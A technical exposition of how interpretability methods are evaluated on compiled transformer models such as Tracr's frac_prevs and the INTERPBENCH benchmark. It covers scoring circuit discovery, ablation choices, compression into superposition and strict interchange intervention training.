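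In a large model, even a low false-positive rate can mean many wrong edges. Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges. A method that found all 1,041 edges of the indirect-object circuit with a false-positive rate of 1% would also return about 319 wrong edges, nearly a quarter of its answer. In the tiny compiled model frac_prevs, a single wrong edge raises the false-positive rate by 9 percentage points. The same AUROC, such as 0.95, can therefore correspond to far more wrong edges on a language model than on a tiny compiled one.

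Some methods choose nodes instead of edges. To compare them with edge-based methods, Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found if the method selected the nodes at both ends, which they acknowledge is a simplification. This can penalize a method that gets every node right. If a method selects exactly the four nodes that frac_prevs uses, the conversion gives it all six edges between them, including the false edges from the embedding to the output and from MLP 1 to the output. Its false-positive rate is then 2/11. Conmy and colleagues also report scores for nodes alone, which is fairer to these methods.

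### How finely to divide the model

The number of true edges depends on how finely we divide the model. If we give each attention layer of the frac_prevs model separate inputs for its queries, its keys and its values (what the head copies), the number of possible edges rises from 15 to 23. The number of true edges rises from four to five, because the edge that carries positions from the embedding to attention 2 splits into one for the query and one for the key. Conmy and colleagues divide the model in yet another way and list 10 true edges for the same program.

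Some mistakes don't lower the score when the labels are coarse. Suppose a method reports that `is_x` feeds the query of attention 2. That would mean where a position attends depends on whether its token is an "x". This is false, because the program uses `is_x` only as the value to be averaged. With whole heads as nodes, the method would still get full marks for the edge from MLP 1 to attention 2.

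The finest division treats each dimension of the residual stream separately, and Conmy and colleagues tried this on compiled models too. The single edge from the embedding to MLP 1 then becomes many edges, and a method has to pick out the edge for the token "x" and leave out the edges for positions, which MLP 1 doesn't need. Researchers can also divide the model by token position. In a small language model that completes Python documentation, one head does two jobs at two positions. The people who first analysed the circuit separated these jobs by treating each position as its own node. Conmy and colleagues couldn't separate them, because their graph had one node for the head's output at all positions.

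Most models in INTERPBENCH, the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, are transformers trained to implement the circuits of compiled programs. The training fixes what each whole head must do, but not how the head divides the work between its query, key and value. Because the methods being tested identify these parts separately, Gupta and colleagues score whole heads instead. If a head's query is in the circuit, the whole head counts as in the circuit, both in the method's answer and in the true circuit. This is better than scoring methods on parts whose roles the training didn't fix, but it means the benchmark can't detect whether a method confuses where a head attends with what it copies.

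### When the label conflicts with the test

According to the program, the edge that carries positions to attention 2 is part of the right answer, but we can work out by hand that resample ablating it has no effect.

To ablate an edge, researchers change only what one node receives from another. In this case, attention 2 receives the embedding of a different input, while MLP 1 still receives the original. If the original input is x, a, c, x and the replacement is a, c, a, x, then at the third token attention 2 receives "token a, position 2" instead of "token c, position 2". This doesn't affect the result, because attention 2 gets its information about tokens from MLP 1. From the ablated edge it reads the position, the constant 1 and the marker for the BOS token, which are all unchanged. The attention scores in this row are therefore still 50, 100, 100, 100 and 0, and the output is still 1/3.

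The same holds at every position and for every replacement input of the same length. Zero ablation gives a different result. If attention 2 receives zeros from the embedding, all its scores are 0, so each position attends equally to BOS and the four tokens. The values of `is_x` are 0 at BOS and 1, 0, 0, 1 at the tokens, so the head outputs 2/5 at every position.

| Ablated edge | Label | Output after resampling from a, c, a, x | Output after zero ablation |
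|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Embedding to attention 2 | true | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 |
| MLP 1 to attention 2 | true | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Embedding to output | false | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

This conflict limits the score of even a flawless method. Suppose a method perfectly measures the effect of resampling each edge. Three of the four true edges have an effect, and the fourth ties at zero with all 11 false edges. If a tie counts as half a win, the AUROC is (33 + 5.5)/44, or 0.875. With pessimistic segments, it is 0.75. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the method had made mistakes.

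Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that resample and mean ablation leave in place whatever stays constant across the inputs. Researchers often want this. In the indirect-object task, it lets them study how the model picks a name without explaining how it handles English grammar. But frac_prevs needs its positions, which are also constant across the inputs.

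Changing either the test or the label would remove the conflict. Conmy and colleagues changed the test by randomizing the position codes in the replacement inputs for their compiled models, because otherwise they couldn't recover any component that depends only on position. Zero ablation also works here. Alternatively, the label for frac_prevs could list three true edges for resample ablation. Miller and colleagues argue that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it, which would justify a separate answer key for each ablation. Either choice is defensible, but a benchmark that takes its labels from the program and its test from resampling will mark correct measurements as errors.

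### Idle, constant and redundant components

The two unused layers of frac_prevs are easy to label because they write nothing to the residual stream, so no kind of ablation applied to them changes the model's output.

A component that writes the same thing on every input is harder to classify. Later layers may rely on its contribution, but resampling can't reveal this. The models in INTERPBENCH can contain such components, because Gupta and colleagues trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect when resampled. Those parts can still add a constant. One of the models has the circuit of the bracket program pair_balance. Resampling the median component outside this circuit changed none of the outputs noticeably (by 0.05 or more), but setting it to zero changed 75% of them by that much. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean their circuits aren't entirely true, but they point out that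 many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, removing one component at a time can miss redundant ones. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads each write a 1, *x* and *y*, and an MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head writes a 1, and 0 if neither does. Removing one head changes nothing, and removing both changes the answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on this model, it deleted the first head it checked and kept the other.

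The answer with one head is wrong by the builder's label, since both heads feed the MLP. But *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a minimality test under which an edge is unnecessary if removing it doesn't significantly change the circuit's performance. The builder's own circuit fails this test because we can remove either head without any loss, while the circuit with one head passes. The smaller circuit is a good answer if we want to know what is enough to produce the output, but not if we want to predict what will happen when someone disables its head in the full model.

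### Several programs for one behaviour

So far, the program itself has not been in doubt, but different programs can produce the same outputs. For example, we can also compute frac_prevs by finding the fraction of tokens that are *not* "x" and subtracting it from 1:

```
not_x = (tokens != "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = 1 - aggregate(prevs, not_x)
```

On x, a, c, x, the averages of `not_x` are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, so the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, as before. The two programs give the same output on every input, but their circuits differ. The subtraction needs MLP 2, which the original did not use. The edge from attention 2 to the output is now false, and the edges from attention 2 to MLP 2 and from MLP 2 to the output are true. A perfect answer for the original model would have a true-positive rate of 3/5 on the new one.

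Looking inside the model rules out some of these alternatives, but not all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

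One search went through the network's subcircuits and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. There were many, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways that were consistent with their activations. The other search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate variables. Its measure of the match was interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions on these neurons that give the output the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms achieved a perfect IIA of 1, each at several places in the network.

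Méloux and colleagues excluded explanations that differ only in their level of detail or that explain different behaviours, since these can all be true at once. The explanations they found conflict about which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it, so a perfect IIA is not enough to single out one explanation. Their networks are tiny and aren't transformers, so we can't infer from them how many rival explanations a language model would have.

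Compiled models have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose a method labels MLP 1 in the original frac_prevs model as computing `not_x`. As before, swapping in MLP 1's activations from a, c, a, x gives the output 0, 0, 0, 1/4. In the program with `not_x`, the same swap gives averages of 1, 1, 1 and 3/4, and subtracting them from 1 gives the same output. The outputs also match for every other swap of this kind, because `not_x` is `is_x` with 0 and 1 exchanged.

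Because we know how the weights were built, we know where the computation happens. A method that also attributes the subtraction to MLP 2 is wrong, because MLP 2 writes nothing. But the variable in MLP 1 can be described in more than one way. The compiler labels it `is_x`, the name the programmer wrote, and "marks the tokens that aren't x" describes the same information. A scorer would reject the second description when comparing names but accept it when comparing the results of swaps.

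Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One could accept any explanation that correctly predicts the model's behaviour or allows people to control it, or add stricter criteria until fewer explanations remain. Under the first view, a method's explanation of a compiled model doesn't fail just because it differs from the builder's label. To count it as a failure, the tester would also need to find an intervention whose result the explanation gets wrong.

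## Compressing compiled models to force superposition

Compiled models lack superposition, a property that makes trained networks hard to interpret. A model with superposition stores features (variables or properties of the text) in directions that aren't all at right angles to each other. Many researchers believe that language models must do this because they keep track of more features than their residual streams have dimensions. Tracr avoids it by giving every s-op its own orthogonal block of dimensions and making the residual stream as wide as the program requires. A method that finds `is_x` in a Tracr model may therefore still fail to find a feature that overlaps with others.

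A stream with two dimensions has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three features in superposition if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is on, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The last two are interference, and a ReLU removes them because they are negative. If the first two features are both on, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so after the ReLU both features still have only half their true values. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are on at once.

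Before Tracr, researchers had studied superposition in detail only in networks of one or two layers that ran very simple algorithms. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress their compiled models into narrower residual streams, both to study superposition in transformers that carry out several steps and to make the models more realistic.

### One projection for every layer

Suppose the original stream has D dimensions and we want only d. The compressed model uses a D × d matrix W, in which each row is the direction that represents one original dimension in the smaller space. When a layer writes a vector *v* of D numbers, the model adds the d numbers of *v*W to the stream. When a layer reads from the stream, the model multiplies the contents by Wᵀ, which turns them back into D numbers.

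Every layer shares the same W, and Lindner and colleagues froze all other weights. Training therefore adjusts only 112 numbers when a model is compressed from 14 dimensions to 8.

If one layer writes *v*, a later layer reads *v*WWᵀ instead of *v*. We can call this product the overlap matrix:

G = W Wᵀ

G is a D × D matrix. The entry Gᵢⱼ is the dot product of the directions for features *i* and *j*, and measures how much of feature *i* leaks into the reading of feature *j*. The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ measures how strongly feature *i* survives. (The paper prints WᵀW for this matrix, but with the shape it gives for W, that product would be d × d.) In the example with three spokes, G has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Without compression, G is the identity matrix. When d is smaller than D, G can't equal the identity because it passes everything through only d dimensions, so some features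 must weaken, vanish or overlap.

Training looks for the W that minimizes the average, over inputs *x*, of two terms:

L_out(W, *x*) + L_layer(W, *x*), where L_layer(W, *x*) = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(*x*) − ĥᵢ(*x*)‖²

Here hᵢ is the output of layer *i* in the original model and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. L_out measures the error in the final answer, using squared error for numerical outputs and cross-entropy for categorical ones. L_layer penalizes differences between hᵢ and ĥᵢ, because a projection could minimize L_out by producing the right answers through different intermediate results. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two terms equally and found that other weightings made little difference. Each run lasted 300,000 training steps and took one to four hours on two CPU cores.

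Training a separate projection for each layer or adjusting the layers' own weights would have given the models more freedom. This might have made them more realistic, but it would also have made them more likely to depart from their programs.

### What frac_prevs keeps

Compression reduced the 14 dimensions of the frac_prevs model to about 6 without hurting its performance. Below that, the error began to rise. Lindner and colleagues then looked at the overlap matrix of a version with 8 dimensions, and they could interpret it because they knew what each of the original 14 dimensions meant.

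The token "x", the variable `is_x` and the output mostly kept their own directions. This reduces interference, for example in the first MLP layer, which detects whether a token is "x". If the first token is "x", the embedding contains a 1 for "x", a 1 for position 0 and a 1 for the constant. The layer's input for "x" also includes any overlap from the directions for the position and the constant. If that overlap were large, the layer could misclassify another token as "x".

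The tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared from the compressed stream. The program only checks whether each token is "x", so it doesn't use the differences between the other tokens.

The directions for the position features weren't orthogonal. This fits earlier findings on superposition, since each token has only one position and so no two of these features are ever active together. However, the frozen attention layer limits how much they can overlap. The program needs all the selected tokens to get equal attention, but Tracr multiplies attention scores by 100 before the softmax. If interference raises one selected token's score by just 0.01, that token gets *e* (about 2.7) times as much attention as each of the other selected tokens.

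The directions for `is_x` and the token "x" also partly overlapped. Lindner and colleagues regard this as new, because compiled programs contain variables that depend on each other. The overlap can be harmless here. If `is_x` survives at a strength of 0.7 and 0.3 of the token feature leaks into its reading, the second attention layer correctly reads 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 at an "x" and 0 at any other token. The two features always agree after the first MLP layer fills in `is_x`, but they aren't exact duplicates, because `is_x` is empty until then.

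For comparison, Lindner and colleagues also compressed the model with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not the program uses them. Suppose inputs have four tokens, each equally likely to be "a", "b", "c" or "x". The feature for "a" is useless for the task but has a variance of 3/16, or about 0.19. The output has a variance of only about 0.10 because it is an average. Unlike PCA, the learned projection kept only what the task needed.

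### A different code for sorting

The second case study compressed the program that sorts a sequence without duplicates. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly. But when Lindner and colleagues compared the outputs of its layers with those of the compiled model, the average cosine similarity was only around 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

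They traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's place in the sorted list. In the compiled model this variable is one-hot, so each place has its own direction. The compressed model seems to use a single dimension instead, with each place at a different point along it. Training thus appears to have replaced a categorical encoding with a numerical one, even though L_layer penalized the change and the layers' weights were frozen.

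The compiler's labels are no longer a reliable answer key once compression has replaced the separate directions for each place with a single direction along which the place increases. A tester using those labels would mark a method wrong for correctly finding the single direction, and right for reporting separate directions that the model no longer uses. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because sorting only requires the model to output the right token at each position.

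Compression can also invalidate labels for connections. In the compiled frac_prevs model, the edge from the embedding to the output is outside the circuit. If compression makes the direction for a position overlap slightly with the direction for the fraction, the output will also read a little of the position. Ablating the edge would then change the answer, though the program has no such connection. A tester would have to measure this interference before using the old list of edges.

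*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the compression as largely unfaithful to the original program. This is a stronger claim than that of Lindner and colleagues, who reported low similarity for some models. Still, a tester can't assume that a particular compressed model is faithful, and has to check each one layer by layer.

Lindner and colleagues also thought the mismatch could be useful. Neural networks often solve algorithmic tasks in ways that surprise researchers, and finding out how usually takes a lot of work. When a compressed model departs from a known program, researchers can look for the one variable that changed instead of reverse-engineering the whole network. The sorting model might therefore be evidence that networks tend to store ranks as numbers. The evidence is weak, though, because this model had to save dimensions and work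 with layers designed for another encoding, and a network that learned to sort from scratch would face different constraints.

### Rotating the stream instead

If the only aim is to stop methods from reading variables off single dimensions, rotating the compiled model's residual stream, an option Lindner and colleagues point out, is safer than compressing it. Rotation replaces W with a square matrix R whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Layers write *v*R and read with Rᵀ. Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix, every layer reads exactly what it would have read without the rotation.

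For example, suppose the two dimensions that hold `is_x` and the output of `frac_prevs` are rotated by 45 degrees. At the last token of x, a, c, x, `is_x` is 1 and the output is 1/2, so the rotated dimensions hold (1 − 1/2)/√2 ≈ 0.35 and (1 + 1/2)/√2 ≈ 1.06. Each mixes both variables, so inspecting either one alone is misleading. But this isn't superposition, because the variables still have perpendicular directions and don't interfere with each other.

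| frac_prevs model | Dimensions | Overlap matrix G | One variable per dimension? | Do the compiler's labels still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 14 | identity | yes | yes |
| Rotated | 14 | identity | no | yes, with the directions rotated too |
| Compressed | 8 | not the identity | no | only if a check confirms it |

Rotation is a useful way to test whether a method depends on the tidy layout of a compiled model, and it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. But it doesn't test whether a method can separate overlapping features, which is why Lindner and colleagues call compression the more comprehensive approach.

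### Looking for superposition in compressed models

Lindner and colleagues suggested trying to undo the compression with dictionary learning, a family of techniques that search for the directions that combine to form a set of activations. Since W is known, researchers could compare the recovered directions with its rows. There seems to be little published work of this kind.

The closest study is by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, who compressed Tracr models for reversing and sorting sequences of up to five numbers. Their aim was to measure how much superposition a network contains. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time out of a large set, on the output of the last layer. They then calculated the share *pᵢ* of the total activation that belonged to each direction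 and combined the shares into a number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

If four directions have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of dimensions in the stream gives the measure of superposition. A result above 1 means the network stores more effective features than the stream has dimensions.

The compiled model for reversal has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, a ratio of roughly 0.3. The sorting model has about 10 effective features. Transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained from scratch on the same tasks had the same numbers of effective features. As compression removed dimensions, the ratio rose towards 1 but never exceeded it. When they compressed the models further, the number of effective features fell with the number of dimensions, and eventually the models stopped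 working.

Bereska and colleagues had expected these models to show a range of superposition levels, which they could use to validate their measure. The measure does respond to superposition in toy models. Across 100 that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, it had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken from the models' weights. The researchers think the compiled programs resist superposition because their features aren't sparse enough. In the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they found more than ten effective features per dimension.

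This seems to contradict Lindner and colleagues, who found overlapping position features in frac_prevs and attributed the overlap to the features' sparsity. Part of the disagreement is about whether sparsity must hold for each feature or for the set of features that are on together. Each position feature is off most of the time, but one position feature is on at every token, as is one value of every other one-hot variable. The number of features on together therefore stays roughly constant, and the program needs all the relevant ones at once.

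The two groups also count features differently. Lindner and colleagues count the dimensions of the compiled model. If frac_prevs loses only the features for "a", "b" and "c", then 11 features share 8 dimensions, which is superposition. Bereska and colleagues count how widely activation is spread over the directions that the autoencoder finds, so two features that always appear together, like `is_x` and the token "x", may count as one. The experiments also used different programs, and Bereska and colleagues added a ReLU to the compression so that small amounts of interference could cancel out. Their result suggests that compressing one small program won't produce the dense superposition of a language model, but given these differences, it doesn't show that Lindner and colleagues were wrong about frac_prevs.

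Bereska and colleagues also did not check whether the directions they found correspond to variables in the programs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns only as candidates for a model's real features. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, such as the size of its dictionary, and are usually more reliable for comparing networks than as absolute numbers. An autoencoder could find 12 directions in the reversal model without any of them matching a variable in the program.

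Gupta and colleagues gave a similar reason for not studying superposition in their benchmark. Each model performs a single task and so has too few features. A compiled model that performed many unrelated tasks, with only one active on each input, might come closer to the sparsity that superposition requires.

### Components that stay empty

Even a compression that preserved the program perfectly would leave the model unrealistic in another way. Gupta and colleagues object that a linear projection doesn't change the model's structure, so components that are entirely zero stay that way. For example, the two idle layers of frac_prevs write nothing to the stream, and their output is still zero after it is multiplied by W.

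This matters for tests of circuit discovery because a method can find the unused components just by checking which ones output zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect AUROC of 1 for its method on four Tracr programs, including frac_prevs and sorting. The ground truth counted part of an attention head as belonging to the circuit if it wrote anything other than zero to the residual stream, so a simple check for zeros would have earned the same score. Compressing the models would not have made this check harder, since the unused heads would still write zeros.

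In a trained transformer, by contrast, the heads and MLP layers outside a circuit usually write to the residual stream. To make such components active in a compiled model, researchers have to train the layers as well as the projection. But a compressed model stays tied to its program mainly because its layers are frozen, so researchers who train them need another way to keep the circuit in place.

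## Training a network to carry a known circuit

Interchange intervention training (IIT) keeps a circuit in place by making it part of the training objective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) introduced the method for neural networks in general. Researchers choose which part of the network should hold each variable of a known program. Gradient descent then adjusts all the network's weights until swapping that part's activations between inputs has the same effect as swapping the variable in the program.

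To train a transformer to carry frac_prevs, for example, we could assign `is_x` to its first MLP layer. With x, a, c, x as the base and a, c, a, x as the source, swapping `is_x` in the program gives the output 0, 0, 0, 1/4. We then run the transformer on the base with its first MLP layer's activations copied from its run on the source, and adjust the weights to bring its output closer to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. For a variable V and the components Π(V) that should hold it, the loss is

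L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(program, *b*, *s*, V), IntInv(network, *b*, *s*, Π(V)))

The sum runs over pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. IntInv is the output after the swap, and Loss is a standard measure of error. The gradient flows back through both runs of the network, so a single step adjusts both how the first MLP layer encodes `is_x` and how the later layers use it.

### Right answers from the wrong variables

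Ordinary training on inputs and outputs doesn't do this job, as Geiger and colleagues illustrate with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45 x₁ + 0.05 x₂
h₂ = 0.05 x₁ + 0.5 x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This is correct for all four input combinations, because the sum exceeds 1 only when both inputs are true, when it is 1.05.

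Suppose h₁ should hold the first input and h₂ the second. We run the network on the base input (false, true), but replace h₁ with its value from the source input (true, false). The program now has two true values, so it outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, below the 1 it needs, so it outputs "false". On ordinary inputs the sum reaches 1 only because each unit also responds slightly to the other unit's input.

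Across both units and every pair of inputs, 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised it to 100%. The loss was still above zero because it also measures how far each output is from its target, but a loss of zero on every pair would guarantee an IIA of 100%.

Geiger and colleagues wanted networks that generalize better, not test cases for interpretability. In one task, an image classifier saw four handwritten digits and had to name the one indicated by the top-left digit. The test images combined digits in ways that never occurred in training. A normally trained classifier scored 99% on the training images and 0% on the test images, while one trained with IIT scored 94% on the test images. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, extra training examples gave a language model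 excellent accuracy but a very low IIA, so good behaviour alone didn't show that the model had the intended variable.

How well IIT works depends on which layer the variable is assigned to. The same language model did worse when the researchers assigned the variable to one of its first few layers than when they used the sixth or a later one. In the image classifier, assigning a variable to layers close to the output didn't work.

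### Components that IIT never swaps

IIT only swaps components that researchers have assigned to a variable. Its loss doesn't stop the rest of the network from doing part of the work. The example that Gupta and colleagues give is a network of three nodes that should compute 3*x* + 2 using only one of them. Suppose the network adds up these three outputs, and we have assigned the program's result to A:

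A = 3*x*, B = *x* + 1, C = 1 − *x*

The sum is always 3*x* + 2, so every answer is right. Copying A from the source into the base run also works. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the program gives 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, and the network gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14. This holds for any pair of inputs because B and C always add up to 2, so the IIT loss is zero. But A doesn't contain the "+ 2", and B and C both affect the output. If we copy only B from the source, the network gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 instead of 5. An answer key that listed only A would penalize a method for correctly reporting that B matters.

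Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to close this gap, also swaps the unassigned components. If U is one of them and *y* is the correct output for the base, the strictness loss is

L_strict = Σ Loss(*y*, IntInv(network, *b*, *s*, U))

In the example, swapping B gives 8 instead of 5, so training pushes B towards a constant value across inputs, which doesn't have to be zero. A network with A = 3*x*, B = 1 and C = 1 satisfies both losses perfectly, but setting B to zero would change every answer to 3*x* + 1.

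SIIT repeatedly takes a batch of base and source inputs and updates the network's weights three times:

1. It picks a program variable at random, swaps it in the compiled model, and swaps the components assigned to it in the network. The update reduces the difference between the two outputs. Only the network's weights change, since the compiled model just supplies the target.
2. It picks an unassigned component at random and swaps it. The update brings the output closer to the correct answer for the base.
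3. It runs the network on the base without any swap, and the update reduces the ordinary error.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures success at the first step. For the second, Gupta and colleagues use strict IIA (SIIA), which measures how often swapping unassigned components leaves the output unchanged.

The two goals conflict. In a short test on four tasks, giving the strictness loss half the weight of the other two losses usually worked best. A lower weight reduced SIIA, and a higher one reduced IIA. Results also varied considerably between runs. On seven tasks, after 20 passes through the training data, the standard deviation averaged about 8 percentage points for SIIA and 9 for IIA.

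### Building INTERPBENCH

INTERPBENCH contains 86 models trained with SIIT. Of these, 85 carry the circuits of Tracr programs, and the other identifies indirect objects. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. Gupta and colleagues ran their experiments on 16 of the Tracr models and the indirect-object model, and added the remaining 69 models later.

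InterpBench compiled each program with Tracr and then trained a new transformer to match the compiled model. Compiled models usually have one or two attention heads per layer, but the new ones have up to four, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. Training continued until the 16 main models reached 100% IIA and 100% SIIA on validation inputs, usually after one to eight hours on a single GPU. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's do.

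The circuits are small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) annotates 84 circuits based on INTERPBENCH with descriptions of what each component does. It describes 163 components, an average of fewer than two per circuit. Ablation results suggest that eight of the 16 main models have only one component in the circuit. Many of their programs treat each token separately, for example by checking whether its length is odd or even, so a single MLP layer can look up the answer.

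The indirect-object model has six layers with four heads each and carries a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. This version first finds the earlier position of a repeated token, then copies the token from that position, and finally raises the scores of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to an entire layer. They applied the two intervention losses only at the last token, where the model must choose a name, and trained the model on ordinary next-token prediction everywhere else.

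*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a model of the same size trained for this task in the same way. Training took 70 hours on one H100, a much faster GPU, so adding even a simple language task can take a lot of compute.

### Do the circuits hold?

Gupta and colleagues tested what the strictness loss adds by training a second set of models with its weight set to zero, which leaves plain IIT. They then resample-ablated one component at a time and measured how often the output changed. In the IIT models, components outside the circuit often changed the output, as the 3*x* + 2 example suggests they could. In the SIIT models, the median component outside the circuit had no effect on any of the 16 main tasks, and the largest effect of any such component was 0.09, in the frac_prevs model. On 11 of the 16 tasks, ablating any component inside the circuit changed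 essentially every output.

The indirect-object model's circuit also has a much clearer boundary than GPT-2 small's. The median component inside the circuit has an effect of 0.99, and no component outside it has an effect above 0.001. This is expected because SIIT trains the model to pass exactly this test.

More demanding checks use ablations that were not used in training. The table shows six of the 16 models. The middle three columns give the share of outputs that changed when the researchers ablated one component. The last column gives the accuracy when they simultaneously replaced every component outside the circuit with that component's average.

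| Program | Inside, resampled | Outside, resampled | Outside, set to zero | Accuracy with everything outside averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs | 1.00 | up to 0.09 | up to 0.43 | 0.0 |
| pair_balance | 0.71 to 0.99 | 0.00 | up to 1.00 | 0.525 |
| Return the input unchanged | 0.00 to 1.00 | up to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.632 |
| Abbreviate each token | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.741 |
| Keep only unique tokens | 0.13 to 1.00 | up to 0.04 | up to 0.11 | 0.889 |
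| Detect spam keywords | 1.00 | 0.00 | up to 0.10 | 1.0 |

In the model that returns its input unchanged, resampling at least one component inside the circuit has no effect on the output. The model can still have an IIA of 100%, as long as swapping the corresponding part of the compiled model doesn't change its output either. In that case, the known circuit includes a component whose value doesn't affect the output of either model.

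Zero ablation gives worse results. In 8 of the 16 models, setting a component outside the circuit to zero changed some of the outputs. In the spam model, zeroing the component in the circuit changed no outputs, while zeroing one outside it changed 10% of them.

Gupta and colleagues found that many of the outside components with large effects barely vary between inputs. This fits the idea that they supply a constant, like B = 1 in the arithmetic example. But some do vary, such as the last MLP layer in a model that counts words by length, and the researchers don't yet understand what these components do.

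Constant outputs can't explain the drop in accuracy in the last column of the table. Mean ablation doesn't change a component that always writes the same vector, because that vector is already its average. Some components outside the circuit must therefore write vectors that vary with the input or with the position in the sequence.

Gupta and colleagues point out that frac_prevs and pair_balance output numbers, which count as wrong if they move by 0.05 or more. The other 14 models, whose accuracies range from 0.632 to 1.0, choose between categories, so their answer changes only if a different category gets the highest score. This explanation is plausible for frac_prevs. If the trained model has four heads in each of its two attention layers, eight of its ten components are outside the circuit. Each could shift the output by 0.01 without any single ablation showing an effect, but together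 they could shift it by 0.08.

The frac_prevs model looks better with a looser tolerance. About 84% of its outputs are within 0.25 of the original's, and about 99% are within 0.5. However, the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 1/2 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5.

Ablating many components at once can also put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which Gupta and colleagues expect to cause errors in realistic models too. This could explain the errors in the model that abbreviates tokens. Averaging any one of the components outside its circuit has no effect, but averaging all of them makes about a quarter of its answers wrong. The same thing would happen if those components duplicated each other's work.

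Given these results, the label "outside the circuit" in INTERPBENCH means only that replacing a component, by itself, with its value on another input from the task leaves the answer unchanged. The component may still supply a constant that the network needs, and the network may fail when all such components are removed together. A method that relies on zero ablation could therefore be marked wrong for correctly reporting that one of them matters. A tester who judged circuits by replacing every component outside them with its average value would reject the labeled frac_prevs circuit, because its accuracy on that test is zero.

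### Training against backup behaviour

The original algorithm computes the strictness loss by swapping one unassigned component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, worried that this would allow backup behaviour, in which one component compensates when another is swapped. They imagine a model with one attention head inside the circuit and two outside it. All three do the same work, and a later MLP layer compares their outputs and ignores any one that differs from the other two. Swapping either outside head alone has no effect, so the strictness loss is zero even though the network uses both.

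The IIT loss would penalise a plain majority vote, though. If we swapped the head inside the circuit, the MLP layer would ignore that change too, and the output wouldn't match the program's. But if the circuit has two heads, a subtler arrangement could pass every test that swaps only one component. For example, the network could follow the circuit's heads unless both disagree with the outside heads, which never happens when only one component changes. Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate about backup behaviour, but they didn't report finding any in a trained model.

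To fix this, they include each unassigned component in the swap with a probability of 50%, so a swap may include one outside head, both, or neither. This also catches components whose effects cancel out. In the 3*x* + 2 example, swapping B and C together leaves the answer at 5 because their changes cancel, but some random selections include only one of them. With eight outside components, however, all eight are swapped together in only one step out of 256 on average.

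Anders and Garriga-Alonso also replaced the three separate updates with a single update on the sum of the losses, because they worried that the original algorithm was moving back and forth between the minima of three different objectives. Gupta and colleagues had tried a single update and got worse results. Anders traced the problem to Adam, the standard algorithm that sets the size of each update using a running average of past squared gradients. Shortening this average from roughly the last 1,000 steps to the last 10 allowed training on the summed loss to converge.

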